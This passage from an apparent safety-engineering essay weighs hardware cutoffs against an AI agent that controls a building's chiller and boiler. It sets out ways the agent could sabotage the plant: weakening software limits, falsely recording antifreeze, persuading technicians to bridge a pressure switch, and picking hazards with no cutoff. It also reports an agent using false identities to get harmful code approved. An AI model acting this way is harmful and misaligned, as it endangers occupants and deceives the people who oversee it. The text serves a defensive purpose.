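Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among several versions of a program achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written every version.

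These results weaken the earlier advice to buy the second protective device from a different maker. If both makers used the same AI model to write their firmware, the two devices may contain the same mistake, and a buyer couldn't tell from the label. The advice still holds for a firmware cutoff paired with a spring-operated one.

### An agent in the building management system

Suppose an agent can change every setting in a building's management system, including setpoints, schedules, alarms and the limits stored in the controllers. It cannot load new firmware or touch anything in the plant room. The building has a chiller like the York machine described earlier and a gas boiler with mechanical limits.

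| Possible harm | Protections the agent can weaken | Protections that hold |
|---|---|---|
| Burst condenser | Fan control, unloading, software cutoff | High-pressure switch; relief valve |
| Frozen evaporator | Limits on water temperature and suction pressure | Flow switch, if its wiring stops the compressor directly |
| Burnt-out compressor motor | Temperature limits in the program | Current limit set on the drive's circuit board |
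| Worn-out compressor | Timers between starts | Delay relay in the control circuit, if the owner has fitted one |
| Overheated boiler | Setpoint, pump control | High-temperature limit; relief valve |
| Dry boiler | Alarms | Low-water cutoff |
| Unburnt gas | None, if the burner control takes no settings from the network | Flame detector; spring-closed gas valves |
| Building too cold | Heating schedule and setpoints | Frost thermostat, if fitted, but only down to its own setting |
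| Building too hot | Cooling schedule and setpoints | None |

Ice is the main hazard to the chiller, and a program that restricts the settings it accepts may not prevent freezing. On the Daikin Applied controller, the agent could get around the restriction by recording that the water contains antifreeze when it doesn't. The remedy is again a water thermostat wired to stop the compressor.

If the agent can also load firmware, several entries in the last column become doubtful, because the flame detector, the motor's current limit and, on this machine, the high-pressure switch may all rely on code. The owner can be sure only of the two relief valves, the boiler's mechanical limit, its low-water cutoff (if that is a float or a simple relay), and any switch that directly breaks the current to a contactor coil or gas valve.

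The table also covers only the hazards someone thought to list. Liquid refrigerant destroyed the compressors at the Israeli food producer, and a high-pressure switch is not designed to prevent that. In a large refrigeration system with a vessel that catches liquid before it reaches the compressor, a float switch in the vessel can stop the compressor when the liquid rises too high. Yeni Şafak also mentions that hackers in France manipulated supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start fires. It does not explain how the fires began, so it is unclear which protection was missing.

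### A technician who believes the agent

Now suppose that the agent can also write to the technician who looks after the chiller. It reports a faulty high-pressure switch and asks the technician to bridge it until a replacement arrives. If the agent succeeds with probability q, the switch is out of action with probability

q + (1 − q) × 0.01

With q = 0.1, this is 0.109. The relief valve still fails one time in a hundred, so the chance of a burst is 0.109 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011 per attack, eleven times the chance without persuasion. Halving the number of technicians who agree would lower the chance of a burst by about 45%, while using a switch that fails half as often would lower it by only 4%.

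A human fraudster can hold only a few such conversations at a time, but an agent could write to the technicians of 10,000 buildings in one afternoon. With these figures, the expected number of bursts among 10,000 chillers would rise from one to eleven.

Agents have already tried to win people over in this way. In the most notable incident at AISI, an agent used false identities to try to get people to approve harmful code for a public software project. A human reviewer refused, and the agent tried again under another name. One refusal is not enough to estimate q, but it shows that a careful person can be an effective barrier.

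The boiler is better protected against the same deception. If the technician bridges its high-temperature limit, it still has the relief valve, and it also has the low-water cutoff unless an automatic feed replaces the lost water. The technician would have to be persuaded to disable a second device for a different reason, which should arouse suspicion.

Since the agent can write work orders in the management system, owners should not let a work order authorise a bypass. A technician who receives a request for a bypass can call the responsible engineer on a number from a printed list and read the pressure gauge on the pipe. A spare switch is also worth its small cost, because the technician can then replace a suspect switch instead of bridging it.

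### Conditions for using the same approach elsewhere

The pressure switch is effective against an AI system because of four conditions: (1) the harm depends on a measurable quantity with a known limit, (2) a device that no message can change responds to that quantity, (3) the equipment has a safe state, and (4) people keep the device in place. The table applies the first three conditions to other harms that an AI system might cause.

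| Possible harm | Quantity with a known limit | Device that no message can change | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst condenser | Pressure | Pressure switch, relief valve | Compressor off |
| Robotic arm striking a person | Whether the gate around the arm is open | Gate switch that cuts power to the motors | Arm stopped, brakes on |
| Overdose from a hospital drug pump | Volume per hour | Narrow tube that restricts the flow | Not always, since the patient may need the drug |
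| Break-in to other computers | None | Disconnected cable | Offline, if the agent has not already copied itself elsewhere |
| Theft of data | None | Disconnected cable | None once a copy is outside |
| Persuasion | None | None | None |

The robotic arm resembles the chiller. If the gate switch breaks the motor circuit directly, an agent that had taken over the arm's program still could not power the motors while the gate was open. The drug pump is more like the vaccine freezer, because a patient may need a second pump as well as a limit on the first.

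Data theft fails the first condition, although engineers can easily measure how much data leaves a building. A stolen password may have a dozen characters and a routine backup billions, so no limit on volume would separate harmful transfers from ordinary ones. Data theft also fails the third condition, because disconnecting a network does not bring back a copy that has already left, whereas stopping a compressor soon lowers the pressure.

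Hardware can still restrict a link to sending data in one direction. In a one-way link, a light source at one end of an optical fibre faces a detector at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back. If the light source is on the building's side, the owner can read the chiller's temperatures from outside, and nobody can send commands in through that link. But an agent inside the building could still use it to send stolen data out. Reversing the link would prevent that but let commands in. The owner therefore has to decide which harm matters more, a choice that a pressure switch doesn't require.

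Persuasion meets none of the conditions. No instrument measures how misleading a message is, and the message itself does the harm. Persuasion also undermines the fourth condition for the other harms in the table, because the people an agent deceives may be the ones who keep the gate switch or the cable in its proper state.

### How far to rely on the analogy

The best argument for relying on cutoffs is that they work equally well however capable the AI system is. AISI's hardened network stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, so an owner protected only by a similar network would have to reassess it with each new model. A spring-operated pressure switch is equally likely to open whichever model sent the harmful command, as long as nobody bridges it. As with the three overheated boilers, the reason for the command doesn't matter, even if it is an aim the model acquired in training. If better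 models make break-ins ten times more common, the switch still makes each break-in a hundred times less likely to burst the condenser.

Against this, an agent that intends harm can choose the hazard that has no cutoff. Suppose that a plant can suffer serious damage in 20 ways, and that good devices protect against 19 of them, each failing one time in a hundred. If random faults lead to all 20 equally often, the average chance that a fault causes damage is

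(19 × 0.01 + 1) / 20 ≈ 0.06

so the devices prevent about 94% of the damage. An agent that knows the plant picks the twentieth way, and the devices prevent none of it. The attack on the Israeli refrigeration system shows that this is a practical problem, and models with engineering knowledge could make it a more common one.

This objection is serious but manageable for a boiler or a chiller. The dangerous energy enters through a fuel valve or a compressor, so engineers can use a Security PHA Review to find the missing protection, and may well use the same models to help. The objection is much stronger for an AI system with general access to computers and people, because nobody can list all the ways it could do harm, and most of them involve nothing a switch could measure.

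A pressure switch makes a chiller unlikely to burst, but that is no reason to think the agent running the chiller can safely have the tenants' records and the staff's email. Access to the email would make it easier for the agent to persuade a technician to bridge the switch.
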